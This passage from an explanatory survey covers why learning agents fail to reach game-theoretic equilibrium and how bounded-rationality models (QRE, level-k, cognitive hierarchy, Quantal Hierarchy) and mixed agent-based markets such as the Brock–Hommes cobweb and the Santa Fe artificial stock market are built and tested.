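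Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, attributed agents' failure to reach equilibrium to *best-reply cycles*. Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match. If Ann shows heads, Bob's best reply is tails. Ann's best reply to that is tails, Bob's is then heads, and Ann's is heads, which brings them back to the start. Among two-player games where each player has two moves and the players' payoffs are unrelated, one in eight contains such a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84% do.

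Competition makes cycles still more common. With ten moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle. Pangallo and colleagues tested whether cycles affect more realistic learners. They drew 1,000 games with 20 moves per player and ran six learning algorithms from 100 starting points in each. The algorithms were reinforcement learning, fictitious play, replicator dynamics and three versions of EWA, one of which had players anticipate each other's next step.

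The predicted failure rate for each game is the number of each player's moves that lie in cycles, divided by the sum of that number and the number of equilibria in definite actions. A game with one equilibrium and a cycle through two moves of each player, for example, has a predicted failure rate of 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. These predictions accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each algorithm failed to settle. The relationship is only statistical, because some algorithms settled in games with cycles and some failed to settle in games without them.

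One objection is that nobody plays random games. Pangallo and colleagues raise it and draw a comparison with ecology. In the early 1970s, the ecologist Robert May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones, and ecologists are still working out how. Real games may also differ from random ones, especially when people have designed the rules.

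The reply is convincing for traffic, which can be modelled as a potential game and so has no best-reply cycles. It is less convincing for price wars, elections and financial trading, where people have many options and their interests conflict. To settle the question, researchers would need to know the payoffs in real conflicts, including the payoffs of moves that nobody made.

Real agents also often have little influence on their surroundings, unlike the players in a random game. In *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) studied agents who see only part of their environment and act on a simplified model of it. In an *empirical evidence equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own model, and each model matches what the agent sees over time. They proved that such agents reach an equilibrium of this kind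 if their actions affect the environment weakly enough.

The convergence proof for agents who always take their best action requires that action to be better than the next best by a clear margin. Competition for an uncrowded bar or road removes that margin, so in the crowded situations that modellers often study, agents may not settle even when each has little influence.

### No rule works for every game

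The random-game studies tested particular learning rules, and a better one might exist. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that no rule in a very broad class can make the equilibria the only long-run outcomes in every game. The theorem covers every rule in which the players' next mixed strategies depend continuously on their current ones, without memory of earlier rounds or chance, however clever and well informed the players are.

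The proof uses a game with three actions per player whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all mixed strategies. That space has no hole in it, so no rule can draw all of it onto the loop. Similarly, a smooth flow that carries the points of a round plate outwards to the rim has to leave at least one point behind, such as the centre, because a plate cannot turn into a ring without tearing.

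Biggar and colleagues point out that this result is narrower than it sounds. A rule that sends players straight to one chosen equilibrium from any starting point always reaches equilibrium. The theorem excludes such a rule only by requiring that all the equilibria on the loop be treated alike. Loops of equilibria also depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost all games have separate equilibria instead, and suitable rules exist for those games.

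Milionis and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about coincidences by showing that the impossibility also holds for approximate equilibria. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, it holds even if players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies, and it applies to every game close enough to the original.

For most games, then, the obstacle seems to be that such rules are hard to compute. Biggar and colleagues also considered rules with a score that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium, as the potential does in a potential game. If both the rule and the score were easy to compute for every game, finding an equilibrium would reduce to a search by step-by-step improvement. Most specialists think this reduction is impossible. Traffic is therefore easy to learn because it has a potential, while games in general probably have no such score that is easy to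 compute.

They have not proved that easily computed rules without such a score must also fail, and they explain why this may be hard to prove. A rule could lead to equilibrium so slowly that observing it for any feasible number of steps would reveal nothing about where the equilibrium is.

### Noise and waiting times

The impossibility theorem does not apply to rules that use chance, and Milionis and colleagues note that some of these do converge. Under one such rule, players repeat their actions if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and their own action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, they will eventually play one twice in a row and stay there. But the search is random, and thirty players with two actions each have over a billion possible combinations, so at one round a day they would probably need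 at least millions of years to find an equilibrium if there is only one.

A small amount of chance can also select among several equilibria. Peyton Young, who analysed Schelling's ring of households, published a general theory of this in 1993, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob. Suppose ten friends each choose messaging app A or B every day. Any two friends get 5 each if they both use A, 3 each if they both use B, and nothing if they use different apps. Every day each friend picks the app that would have done better against the previous day's ten choices, but with probability 5% picks the other one by mistake.

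App A does better if at least four of the ten used it the day before, so if everyone is on B, four mistakes on the same day are enough to move the group to A. This happens about once in three years. Moving the group back to B takes seven mistakes on the same day, which happens about once in 33,000 years. Over a very long time, the group spends more than 99.9% of its days on A.

Young showed that as mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at the equilibria that are hardest to leave approaches 100%, even if other equilibria are better. Suppose app B can also read messages from A, so that a B user gets 4 from a friend on A. A now does better only if at least eight friends used it, so it takes three mistakes to leave A but eight to leave B. When mistakes are rare, the friends therefore spend nearly all their time on B and get 3, although they would all get 5 on A.

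These results can be irrelevant over any period that matters to people. In the original version with 100 friends instead of ten, moving from B to A takes 38 mistakes on the same day. The average wait is about 3 × 10²⁰ years, roughly twenty billion times the age of the universe. A modeller who simulates a century will see the group stay on whichever app it started with. For practical purposes, the group's starting point therefore matters more than the equilibrium that noise would eventually select.

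A simulation stopped too early can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that players never reach equilibrium when they eventually would. Sanders and colleagues found runs in which strategies appeared to move chaotically for a long time and then suddenly settled.

Who interacts with whom can matter far more than the size of the group. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that noise selects an equilibrium much faster when people respond only to their neighbours. If the 100 friends form a ring and each exchanges messages only with the two people next to them, app A becomes the better choice for anyone with even one neighbour who uses it. When two neighbours choose A by mistake on the same day, which happens about once every four or five days, they stay on A, and the people on either side of them switch to it the next day. Within about two months, almost the whole ring is using A.

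## Models that set the degree of rationality by a number

In the messaging-app example, each friend picked the wrong app 5% of the time, however much they lost by it. People usually take more care when a mistake would hurt them more. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into game theory with *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best one. One number, λ (lambda), sets how strongly their choices depend on the payoffs. In other models, the number is how many steps ahead players reason.

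### Choosing better actions more often

In the most common version, *logit* QRE, a player chooses action i with probability

pᵢ = exp(λuᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where uᵢ is the action's expected payoff and the sum runs over all the player's actions. At λ = 0 payoffs make no difference and the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player chooses the best action more and more often. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.03, an action worth 10 cents more than another is exp(0.3), or 1.35, times as likely, and one worth a dollar more is about 20 times as likely.

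Expected payoffs depend on what the other players do, and in a QRE each player responds in this way to the others' actual choice probabilities. Players make mistakes, but they know how often everyone else makes them. As λ grows without limit, a logit QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. EWA learners apply the same formula to their scores, so if their play settles, it settles at a logit QRE with λ = β/α.

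In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested Nash equilibrium with games that people played only once. In a version of matching pennies, a row player chooses Top or Bottom and a column player chooses Left or Right. The row player gets 80 cents and the column player 40 for Top–Left or Bottom–Right, and the payoffs are reversed otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one half.

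Goeree and Holt then raised the row player's payoff for Top–Left from 80 cents to 320. In a mixed equilibrium, the row player's probabilities have to leave the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The column player's payoffs did not change, so the row player should still choose Top half the time, and only the column player's probabilities should change. If q is the probability of Left, Top is worth 320q + 40(1 − q) and Bottom is worth 40q + 80(1 − q), and these are equal when q is one eighth. In a third version, the Top–Left payoff was 44 cents. The table shows what the 25 players in each role did.

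| Row player's payoff for Top–Left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium predicts play in the first version almost perfectly. In the other two, it comes fairly close for the column players but fails completely for the row players, who chose the option where their own payoff had improved. Goeree and Holt suspect that the equilibrium sometimes predicts well only by coincidence, when mistakes in either direction cost about the same.

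A logit QRE predicts the direction of the change. Column players who choose imprecisely pick Left more than one time in eight, and this makes Top the better choice. Solving the two players' formulas together for the 320-cent version gives these results:

| λ (payoffs in cents) | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 1 | 52% | 13% |
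| Observed | 96% | 16% |

The predicted share of Top rises and then falls back to one half as the players approach full rationality. It never exceeds about 85%, so no single λ for both roles can reproduce the 96% that Goeree and Holt observed. In the 44-cent version, the prediction never falls below about 35%, but only 8% of the row players chose Top.

Another of their games shows more clearly why the cost of a mistake matters. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each name a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one also pays a penalty R to the other. Each player earns the most by naming one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180, whatever the penalty. Nearly 80% of the players named 180 when R was 180, but about as many named 300 when R was 5.

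If the other player names a number at random and R is 5, naming 300 earns about 235 on average and naming 180 earns about 185. If R is 180, naming 300 earns about 61 and naming 180 earns about 359. When the penalty is small, high numbers become attractive as soon as a few people name them, which leads others to name them too. Experience does not necessarily undo the effect. In a repeated version with numbers from 80 to 200, the average rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth when R was 5. When R was 80, the average ended at 81, almost at the equilibrium.

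### Reasoning a few steps ahead

The row players who chose Top may not have thought about equilibrium. Against a column player who picks at random, Top earns an average of 180 cents in the 320-cent version and Bottom earns 60. A column player who expects the row player to reason like this will choose Right. In the 44-cent version the same reasoning leads to Bottom and Left, which most players chose.

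This is *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Here the row players behave like level 1 and the column players like level 2.

The standard test is a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average cannot be more than 66.7, so there is no point in naming a higher number. If everyone realises this, nobody goes above 66.7, so there is no point in going above 44.4. The next limit is 29.6, and the limits keep falling towards 0, the only equilibrium. Each step requires one more layer of knowledge that others are rational, and reaching 0 requires common knowledge of it.

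In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 people each. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. She varied the multiplier and counted steps of reasoning from 50, the average of random guesses. With a multiplier of two thirds, one step leads to a guess of 33.3 and two steps to 22.2. The table shows the first-round results.

| Multiplier | One step from 50 | Two steps | Average guess | Multiplier × average |
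|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| 4/3 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.1 | 80.2 |

With the two lower multipliers, almost half of the guesses were close to one or two steps of reasoning. In each set of sessions, only 6 to 10% of guesses were at three or more steps, and nobody guessed 0 when the multiplier was below one. Starting from 50 explains the results better than starting from 100. With a multiplier of 4/3, every step from 100 is still 100, yet many people guessed near 67, which is one step up from 50.

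With multipliers below one, guesses fell over the four rounds, but people did not reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two steps. Nagel explains the fall by simple learning, in which people adjust in whichever direction would have done better last time. She also found no sign that people allowed for their own effect on the average. Doing so would lower the level-1 guess from 33.3 to 32.6 in a group of 15.

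The last column of the table shows that two steps was about the right number with the lower multipliers. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would almost certainly have lost. A player who stopped early may therefore have been able to go further, because anyone who expects others to stop should stop soon after them.

The same game with only two players helps separate these explanations. With two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so naming 0 is never worse than naming any other number, whatever the other player does. Most students who play it still name a number above 0. Doubts about the other player cannot explain that, so at least some of the early stopping comes from the players' own limits.

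Level-k players expect everyone else to be exactly one level below them, which is hard to believe of a mixed group. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong replaced this assumption with their *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ (tau). If τ is 1.5, for example, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the player names two-thirds of this, 26.7, while a level-2 player in the level-k model would name 22.2. Level 3 names 23.9 and level 4 names 22.8. Even players at very high levels never name a number near 0, because they still expect some people to guess at random. The predicted average for the whole population is about 33.5, not far from the 36.7 in Nagel's sessions.

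### Relaxing both assumptions at once

Full rationality in a game combines exact best replies with correct beliefs about the other players. QRE keeps the correct beliefs but not the exact best replies, whereas level-k and cognitive hierarchy models do the opposite. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, 10% of the guesses were above 67. No belief about others makes such a guess a best reply, so level-k players above level 0 never make it, but players in a QRE, who make errors, sometimes do. However, players in a standard QRE cannot overestimate how badly others will play, whereas level-k players can.

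*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) relaxes both assumptions in the Quantal Hierarchy model, which has one number for each.

| Model | Exact best replies? | Correct beliefs about others? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
| QRE | No; λ sets how sharply players choose | Yes |
| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | Yes | No; k or τ sets how far players reason |
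| Quantal Hierarchy | No; β sets how sharply players choose | No; γ sets how much less sharply they expect others to choose |

A player in this model chooses with sharpness β, which works much like λ in the logit formula. She expects the next player in her chain of reasoning to choose with sharpness βγ, the one after that with βγ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Once the sharpness is practically zero, the chain ends with a player who chooses at random, and she works back from there to her own choice. If γ is 1, every player in the chain has the same sharpness and the model becomes a form of logit QRE. If β is also infinite, the model gives the equilibrium of fully rational players.

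Evans and Prokopenko illustrate this with a player who asks for a percentage of a pie. A second player gets what is left by accepting and 50 by refusing. If the second player never errs, the best request is 49. If the first player still picks the best request exactly but expects the second to use the logit formula with a sharpness of 0.1, the best request is 39, which would succeed 75% of the time, whereas 49 would fail almost half the time. If the expected sharpness is only 0.01, the first player expects the offer to hardly affect the second player's decision and should ask for all 100. Expecting others to be less rational may therefore make a player either more cautious or more greedy, depending on how much less rational they seem.

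Evans and Prokopenko tested their model against four others on 24 sets of experimental results from four kinds of game. They fitted each model to part of the data and measured its errors on the rest. Their model had the best average rank, 1.37, followed by QRE at 1.75, cognitive hierarchy at 3.2, level-k at 4.12 and Nash equilibrium at 4.55. Relaxing the assumption of exact best replies seems to matter more than relaxing the assumption of correct beliefs, since QRE did much better than cognitive hierarchy and level-k, which relax only the second.

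QRE outperformed the combined model in the guessing game, except among people who played it in the laboratory. In the Quantal Hierarchy model, more rational players' guesses cluster tightly around one number, but real groups of experienced players also include people who guess badly. Evans and Prokopenko suggest fitting the model to beginners and experts separately.

### Crises in the crowded bar

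Evans and Prokopenko (2022), in *Bounded strategic reasoning explains crisis emergence in multi-agent market games*, put 100 agents of this kind into Arthur's bar, which they treat as a simple market that people can enter or stay out of. Each agent's chain of reasoning ends with someone who goes if going would have been the better choice last time. Each agent's β starts close to zero and rises by a fixed amount every week. This amount differs between agents, as does γ, which stays constant.

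Suppose the bar was quiet last week. The simplest agents will go. An agent who expects everyone to do that will stay at home, and one who in turn expects everyone to stay at home will go. When agents reason to different depths, their choices roughly balance, but when many reason to a similar depth, they make the same choice and attendance swings. Evans and Prokopenko found that changes in the variety of β across the population helped to predict changes in the size of the swings. Because the agents learn at different speeds, the variety eventually returns and the swings die down.

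They counted a crisis whenever attendance changed by more than three standard deviations from its average change. They also estimated a *tail index*, which describes how quickly extreme changes become rarer as they get larger. With an index of 2, a change twice as large is 2² = 4 times rarer. Many real markets have an index between 1 and 4. These are the results for a bar with room for 60 of the 100 agents:

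| Agents | Share of changes that are crises | Tail index (largest 5% of changes) | How much rarer a change twice as large is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Prokopenko's agents | 1.1% | 2.5 | 6 times |
| Agents with forecasting rules, as in Arthur's simulation | 0.6% | 4.9 | 30 times |
| Agents who choose at random | 0.3% | 5.8 | 56 times |

A normal distribution would also give 0.3%. In the new model, large swings tended to follow other large swings for up to five weeks, as they do in financial markets. With Arthur's kind of agent, this usually lasted no more than a week.

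The simulation shows that limited reasoning about others can cause sudden crises without any outside news. It is much weaker evidence that real crashes happen this way. The model has no prices, so changes in attendance are compared with changes in market prices. A crisis is large only relative to the usual changes in the same simulation. When the bar had room for 40 agents, Arthur's kind of agent produced more crises (1.0% against 0.7%). Minority-game agents who can stay out of the market also produce occasional extreme changes, without reasoning about one another. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need evidence of how real traders reason.

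### What a good fit proves

QRE has matched results from auctions, bargaining and many other laboratory games, and Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that it should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, questioned how much this success proves. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, players add a random error to each action's payoff and choose the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of errors. Haile and colleagues proved that if the distribution is left open, QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any finite game, provided players sometimes choose each action. This holds even if the errors average zero and are independent across actions.

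Their proof is simple when players have two actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 cents less than the other, yet 70% of players choose it. Suppose also that the error on the worse action is +12 cents with probability 70% and −28 cents with probability 30%, and that the better action has no error. The errors average zero, because 0.7 × 12 = 0.3 × 28. But 70% of the time the worse action looks 2 cents better, so 70% of players choose it. The model fits this result perfectly, and with a different error distribution it would fit 20% or 90% just as well.

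The logit formula is less flexible. It never allows players to choose a worse action more often than a better one, so it rules out this example. When players have three or more actions, it can rule out all but a narrow range of outcomes, though in small games it may rule out much less. Haile and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work out which outcomes their version of the model could have produced before they treat a good fit as evidence for it.

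The matching-pennies game shows why this is useful. With one λ for both roles, the logit model cannot produce the observed 96% Top. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found the same problem in similar games in 2000 and proposed a separate λ for each player. In the 320-cent version, this gives a λ of about 0.28 for the row players and about 0.045 for the column players. These values fit the results exactly, but they are two free parameters fitted to two observations. The fit would be informative only if the same values also worked in another game.

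Supporters of QRE have replied to the charge that it can never be wrong by restricting its definition. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey require players to choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff, whatever the exact formula. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The matching-pennies results satisfy this condition, since players chose Top and Right more often. Given what the column players did, Top was worth 84.8 cents and Bottom 73.6, and given what the row players did, Right was worth 78.4 cents and Left 41.6. With this restriction, data can contradict QRE, but it predicts only which action people will choose more often, not by how much.

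Haile and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which assumes that errors follow the same distribution in several related games and checks whether the model predicts how behaviour changes between them. A second objection is that the fitted numbers may not carry over from one game to another. In Evans and Prokopenko's comparison, the best-fitting λ ranged from 0.04 in a bargaining game to 84 in a market entry game.

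Part of this difference comes from units. Because λ multiplies payoffs, measuring them in cents instead of dollars makes λ a hundred times smaller. Evans and Prokopenko acknowledge that their β has the same problem and suggest looking for a standardised version. But τ, which counts steps of reasoning and has no units, also varied. It was about 0.7 in the market-entry game and about 5.5 in the guessing game, where Nagel's subjects mostly took one or two steps. So τ does not seem to measure an ability that stays fixed across games.

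In level-k models, the modeller also decides what level 0 does. Evans and Prokopenko had level-0 players choose at random in their 2021 comparison and had them react to last week's attendance in the simulated bar. Both rules are sensible, but the behaviour of all the higher levels depends on which one the modeller picks.

Within a single kind of game, the fitted λ varies more as one would hope. In the market-entry game it rose from 10 to about 80 as people gained experience, and in the guessing game it was 1.2 for laboratory subjects and 3.0 for game theorists. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, added risk aversion to QRE and fitted a range of matching-pennies games very well. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across the games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices. This is good evidence that the combined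 model captures something real, but the estimate that carried over between settings was the one for risk aversion.

Some modellers give agents different numbers. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw each simulated agent's penalty on thinking from a bell curve, where zero means full rationality, and let the agents learn by trial and error. A population of 100 agents then needs only two fitted numbers, the mean and the spread. Experts and beginners can learn in response to one another, but researchers still have to estimate both numbers for each setting.

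Engineers can use λ without claiming that it measures anything about people. In a traffic simulator for testing self-driving cars, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, adjust λ to make the simulated drivers more or less erratic and so create dangerous situations. Gonzales and colleagues use QRE because it is stable when payoffs are only estimates. If an agent estimates the payoffs of two actions at 10.0 and 10.1, a tiny correction can reverse their order and switch the best reply from one action to the other. Under QRE with λ = 1, swapping the two estimates lowers the probability of the second action only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

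## Rational and rule-following agents in the same model

A fully rational agent in a real market would have to predict the behaviour of people who are not fully rational. Some models therefore put both kinds of agent in one population and let them interact. The simplest start from the market for which John Muth invented rational expectations.

### Muth's market, solved twice

Suppose the producers in Muth's market are farmers, and nobody can store the crop. With every number again a deviation from its usual level, buyers want −dp units at a price p. Farmers who expect a price of pᵉ supply spᵉ + u units, where u is a weather shock. Supply equals demand when

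p = −(spᵉ + u)/d.

If ū is the shock the farmers expect, their rational forecast must satisfy pᵉ = −(spᵉ + ū)/d, so pᵉ = −ū/(d + s). With d = 2, s = 1 and an expected shock of 3, this gives the forecast of −1 found earlier. If nobody can foresee the shocks, ū is 0, so the farmers always forecast the usual price, and one season's weather has no effect on the next season's price.

Naive farmers expect last season's price to continue. Without shocks, the gap between the price and its usual level is then multiplied by −s/d each season. With d = 2 and s = 1, the price moves to the other side of its usual level every season but ends up only half as far away, so it settles down. With d = 0.5 and s = 1.35, it ends up 2.7 times as far away. A price that starts 0.1 too high is 0.27 too low the next season, then 0.73 too high, then 1.97 too low, and after ten seasons the gap would exceed 2,000. The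 four firms that replied to last year's output overshot in much the same way.

Muth (1961) argued in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* that such theories "do not assume enough rationality". Anyone who knew the equations could profit from the farmers' mistakes, for instance by running a farm or selling them forecasts. This opportunity disappears only when the farmers' average forecast matches the theory's. Individual farmers can still be wrong, provided that, unlike naive farmers, they are not all wrong in the same direction.

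### When good forecasts cost money

Muth's argument leaves out the cost of forecasting. In *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997), each farmer chooses every season between a free naive forecast and a perfect one that costs money. The perfect forecast accounts for everything that affects the price, including how many farmers use the naive one.

A farmer whose forecast is wrong by e plants the wrong amount and loses (s/2)e² in profit. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) uses d = 0.5 and s = 1.35 and sets the price of the perfect forecast at 1. Buying it is then worthwhile whenever the crop price moves by more than 1.22. Farmers can't know this in advance, so they compare how the two methods performed last season. They then choose by the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, with λ = 5 in the example below.

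The table follows the market from a price 0.1 above its usual level, with almost nobody buying forecasts.

| Season | Price | Profit a naive farmer lost through the wrong forecast | Farmers who buy the perfect forecast for next season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – | 0.7% |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 4 | −1.22 | 2.44 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | −0.0004 | 0.00 | 0.7% |
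| 12 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1% |
| 14 | −0.84 | 0.92 | 40% |
| 15 | 0.66 | 1.51 | 93% |
| 16 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3% |

At first the perfect forecast is only slightly better than the naive one, so almost no farmers buy it. The price therefore swings further each season, until in season 4 a naive farmer loses more than twice what the perfect forecast would have cost. Almost all farmers buy it for season 5, and the price returns to normal. The two forecasts then agree, so by season 6 almost all farmers have gone back to the free naive forecast, and the swings start to grow again.

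The price swings start from a tiny gap this time and take until season 14 to become large. That swing is a little smaller than the first, so only 40% of farmers respond by paying, and the market needs two seasons to calm down. The price also ends up further from its usual level than it did in season 5, so the next large swing comes sooner, in season 20. The price is chaotic even though the model contains no randomness, because small differences in where one episode ends are multiplied by about 2.6 every season, so the timing and size of later episodes cannot be predicted far ahead.

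The market would be stable if at least 31% of farmers always bought the forecast. When λ, which measures how carefully farmers choose between the methods, is below about 0.78, enough of them buy it by mistake even when it isn't worth the money. The price becomes less stable as farmers choose more carefully. Each purchase helps steady the price for everyone, but farmers have no reason to pay for the forecast once the price is steady. If the perfect forecast is free, the price always settles. Hommes and Brock also proved that a λ drawn at random has a positive probability of producing chaos.

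The result depends on how poor the free forecast is. A free forecast that averages many past prices can keep the same market stable. The farmers are also only partly rational in choosing forecasts. Half of them buy the paid forecast for season 6 because it would have broken even in season 5, although the price is about to stop changing. A fully rational farmer would consider whether the forecast will be useful next season.

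### A stock market with evolving forecasts

The farmers can choose only between two ready-made methods, whereas the traders in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) develop their own. The paper's model is the Santa Fe Institute's artificial stock market, and its traders reason much as the visitors to Arthur's bar do.

Each of 25 traders divides their money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a share that pays a varying dividend. Each holds 100 forecasting rules, such as "if the price has risen for three periods, next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's". A rule's conditions can concern *fundamentals*, such as whether the price is high relative to the dividend, or *technical* information, meaning past price movements. Traders act on the rules that fit the current situation and have been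 most accurate. From time to time, a genetic algorithm replaces a trader's worst rules with altered or recombined copies of better ones.

If all the traders had rational expectations, economists could calculate the share price from the dividend. Arthur and colleagues first fixed every rule at the rational forecast and checked that the program reproduced this price. Then they let the traders start from scattered forecasts and learn, in 25 runs of 250,000 periods.

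When the genetic algorithm ran once every 1,000 periods on average, the price converged to its rational-expectations value. If most traders forecast roughly correctly, the price ends up close to their forecast, and traders who forecast differently are proved wrong. The traders gradually stopped using technical conditions. When the algorithm ran every 250 periods, technical conditions spread and stayed. Traders exchanged about three times as many shares, and quiet and busy spells alternated as they do in the price of IBM shares. The price also drifted from its rational value in bubbles that ended in crashes. Arthur and colleagues explain this by rules that reinforce one another. If enough traders happen to believe that a rising price will keep rising, they buy, and the price rises.

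The bubbles were small, however. The two price series look almost the same until one magnifies the difference, and the standard deviation of returns was 2.10 in both.

Joshi, Parker and Bedau, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, used the same program to work out what traders should do. They found that each trader earned more by using technical rules, whatever the others did, but that all of them would have earned more if nobody had used those rules.

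### A bias in the mutations

Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, traced part of these findings to a fault in the genetic algorithm. Every rule has a fixed number of slots, and each slot either contains a condition or is empty. When the program mutated a slot, it had a two-in-three chance of switching it from filled to empty or from empty to filled. Mutation by itself therefore pushes rules towards having half their slots filled. If 10% of slots are filled, 63% of the slots that mutate will be filled afterwards.

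Other parts of the program worked in the opposite direction, so the share of filled slots never reached one half. Because most slots were empty, mutation mostly added conditions, and it did so more often in runs where the genetic algorithm ran more often. An increase in technical conditions was therefore poor evidence that traders had found them useful.

Ehrentreich wrote a version in which mutation has no such tendency and rules cannot contradict themselves. Its traders stopped using conditions altogether, however often the algorithm ran. But when Ehrentreich gave them a pattern to find, by making the dividend follow a regular cycle, they used some conditions heavily and predicted prices much better than traders who had no conditions.

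The speed of learning still mattered, but only at much higher speeds. The table compares the corrected program's results with those for the original, published in 1999 by Blake LeBaron, one of its designers, and colleagues. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme price movements are, and is 0 for a normal distribution.

| Genetic algorithm runs every | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, corrected | Trading volume, original | Trading volume, corrected |
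|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 periods | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 250 periods | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 20 periods | – | 0.05 | – | 0.88 |
| 1 period | – | 9.05 | – | 1.36 |

Ehrentreich also disputed the prisoner's dilemma. In the corrected market, technical traders did slightly better only at the start, before the price reached equilibrium.

Ehrentreich's correction has its own problem, because once all of a trader's slots are empty, mutation can never fill one again. The chance that mutation fills an empty slot depends on how many of the trader's slots are already filled. In a small population of rules, chance alone may empty them all, much as a rare gene can die out without being harmful. A chapter in Ehrentreich's later book, *Selection, Genetic Drift, and Technical Trading* (2008), concludes that the traders gave up conditions as a side effect of this process, which biologists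 call genetic drift.

The original program tended to add technical conditions and the corrected one tended to lose them, both partly for reasons unrelated to profit, so neither shows whether technical trading is profitable in such a market. The finding that slow learners end up near the rational-expectations price is much more reliable, since both versions produced it.

### Firms that learn to maximise profit

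More recent models use reinforcement learning to add optimising agents to a population of rule-followers. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, started from an existing ABM of a whole economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 firms that make machines and 100 that make consumer goods. They replaced between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with firms that learn to maximise profit.

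Shoppers in this economy visit a few consumer-goods firms at random each period and buy from the cheapest first, and any unsold goods perish. The number of firms they visit controls how strongly the firms compete, and Brusatin and colleagues varied it from 2 to 10.

The ordinary firms follow a rule of thumb based on whether they sold everything and how their price compared with the average. A firm that sold out at a below-average price raises its price slightly. If it sold out at a higher price, it leaves the price alone and increases its output. A firm with unsold goods cuts its price if it was charging the average or more, and otherwise cuts its output.

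The learning firms see the same two things, as percentages rounded to a few levels. They use *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. Here an action is a percentage change in price combined with a percentage change in output. After each period, the firm updates the score of what it just did:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × (profit + 0.95 × best score available in the new situation).

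The last term makes the firm take future profits into account, with those about 14 periods away counting half as much as today's. Going bankrupt carries a penalty of −100. The firms trained over 100 simulated histories of 5,000 periods each. They acted entirely at random in the first history, then gradually less often, down to 1% of the time. Brusatin and colleagues then tested them in 20 more histories.

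The learning firms earned more than the rule-following ones, and they found three ways of doing so.

| Strategy | What the firm does | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Makes very little and charges extremely high prices | One learning firm, with shoppers visiting only two or three firms |
| Dumping | Stays just below competitors' prices and sells as much as it can | One or two learning firms, with shoppers visiting more firms |
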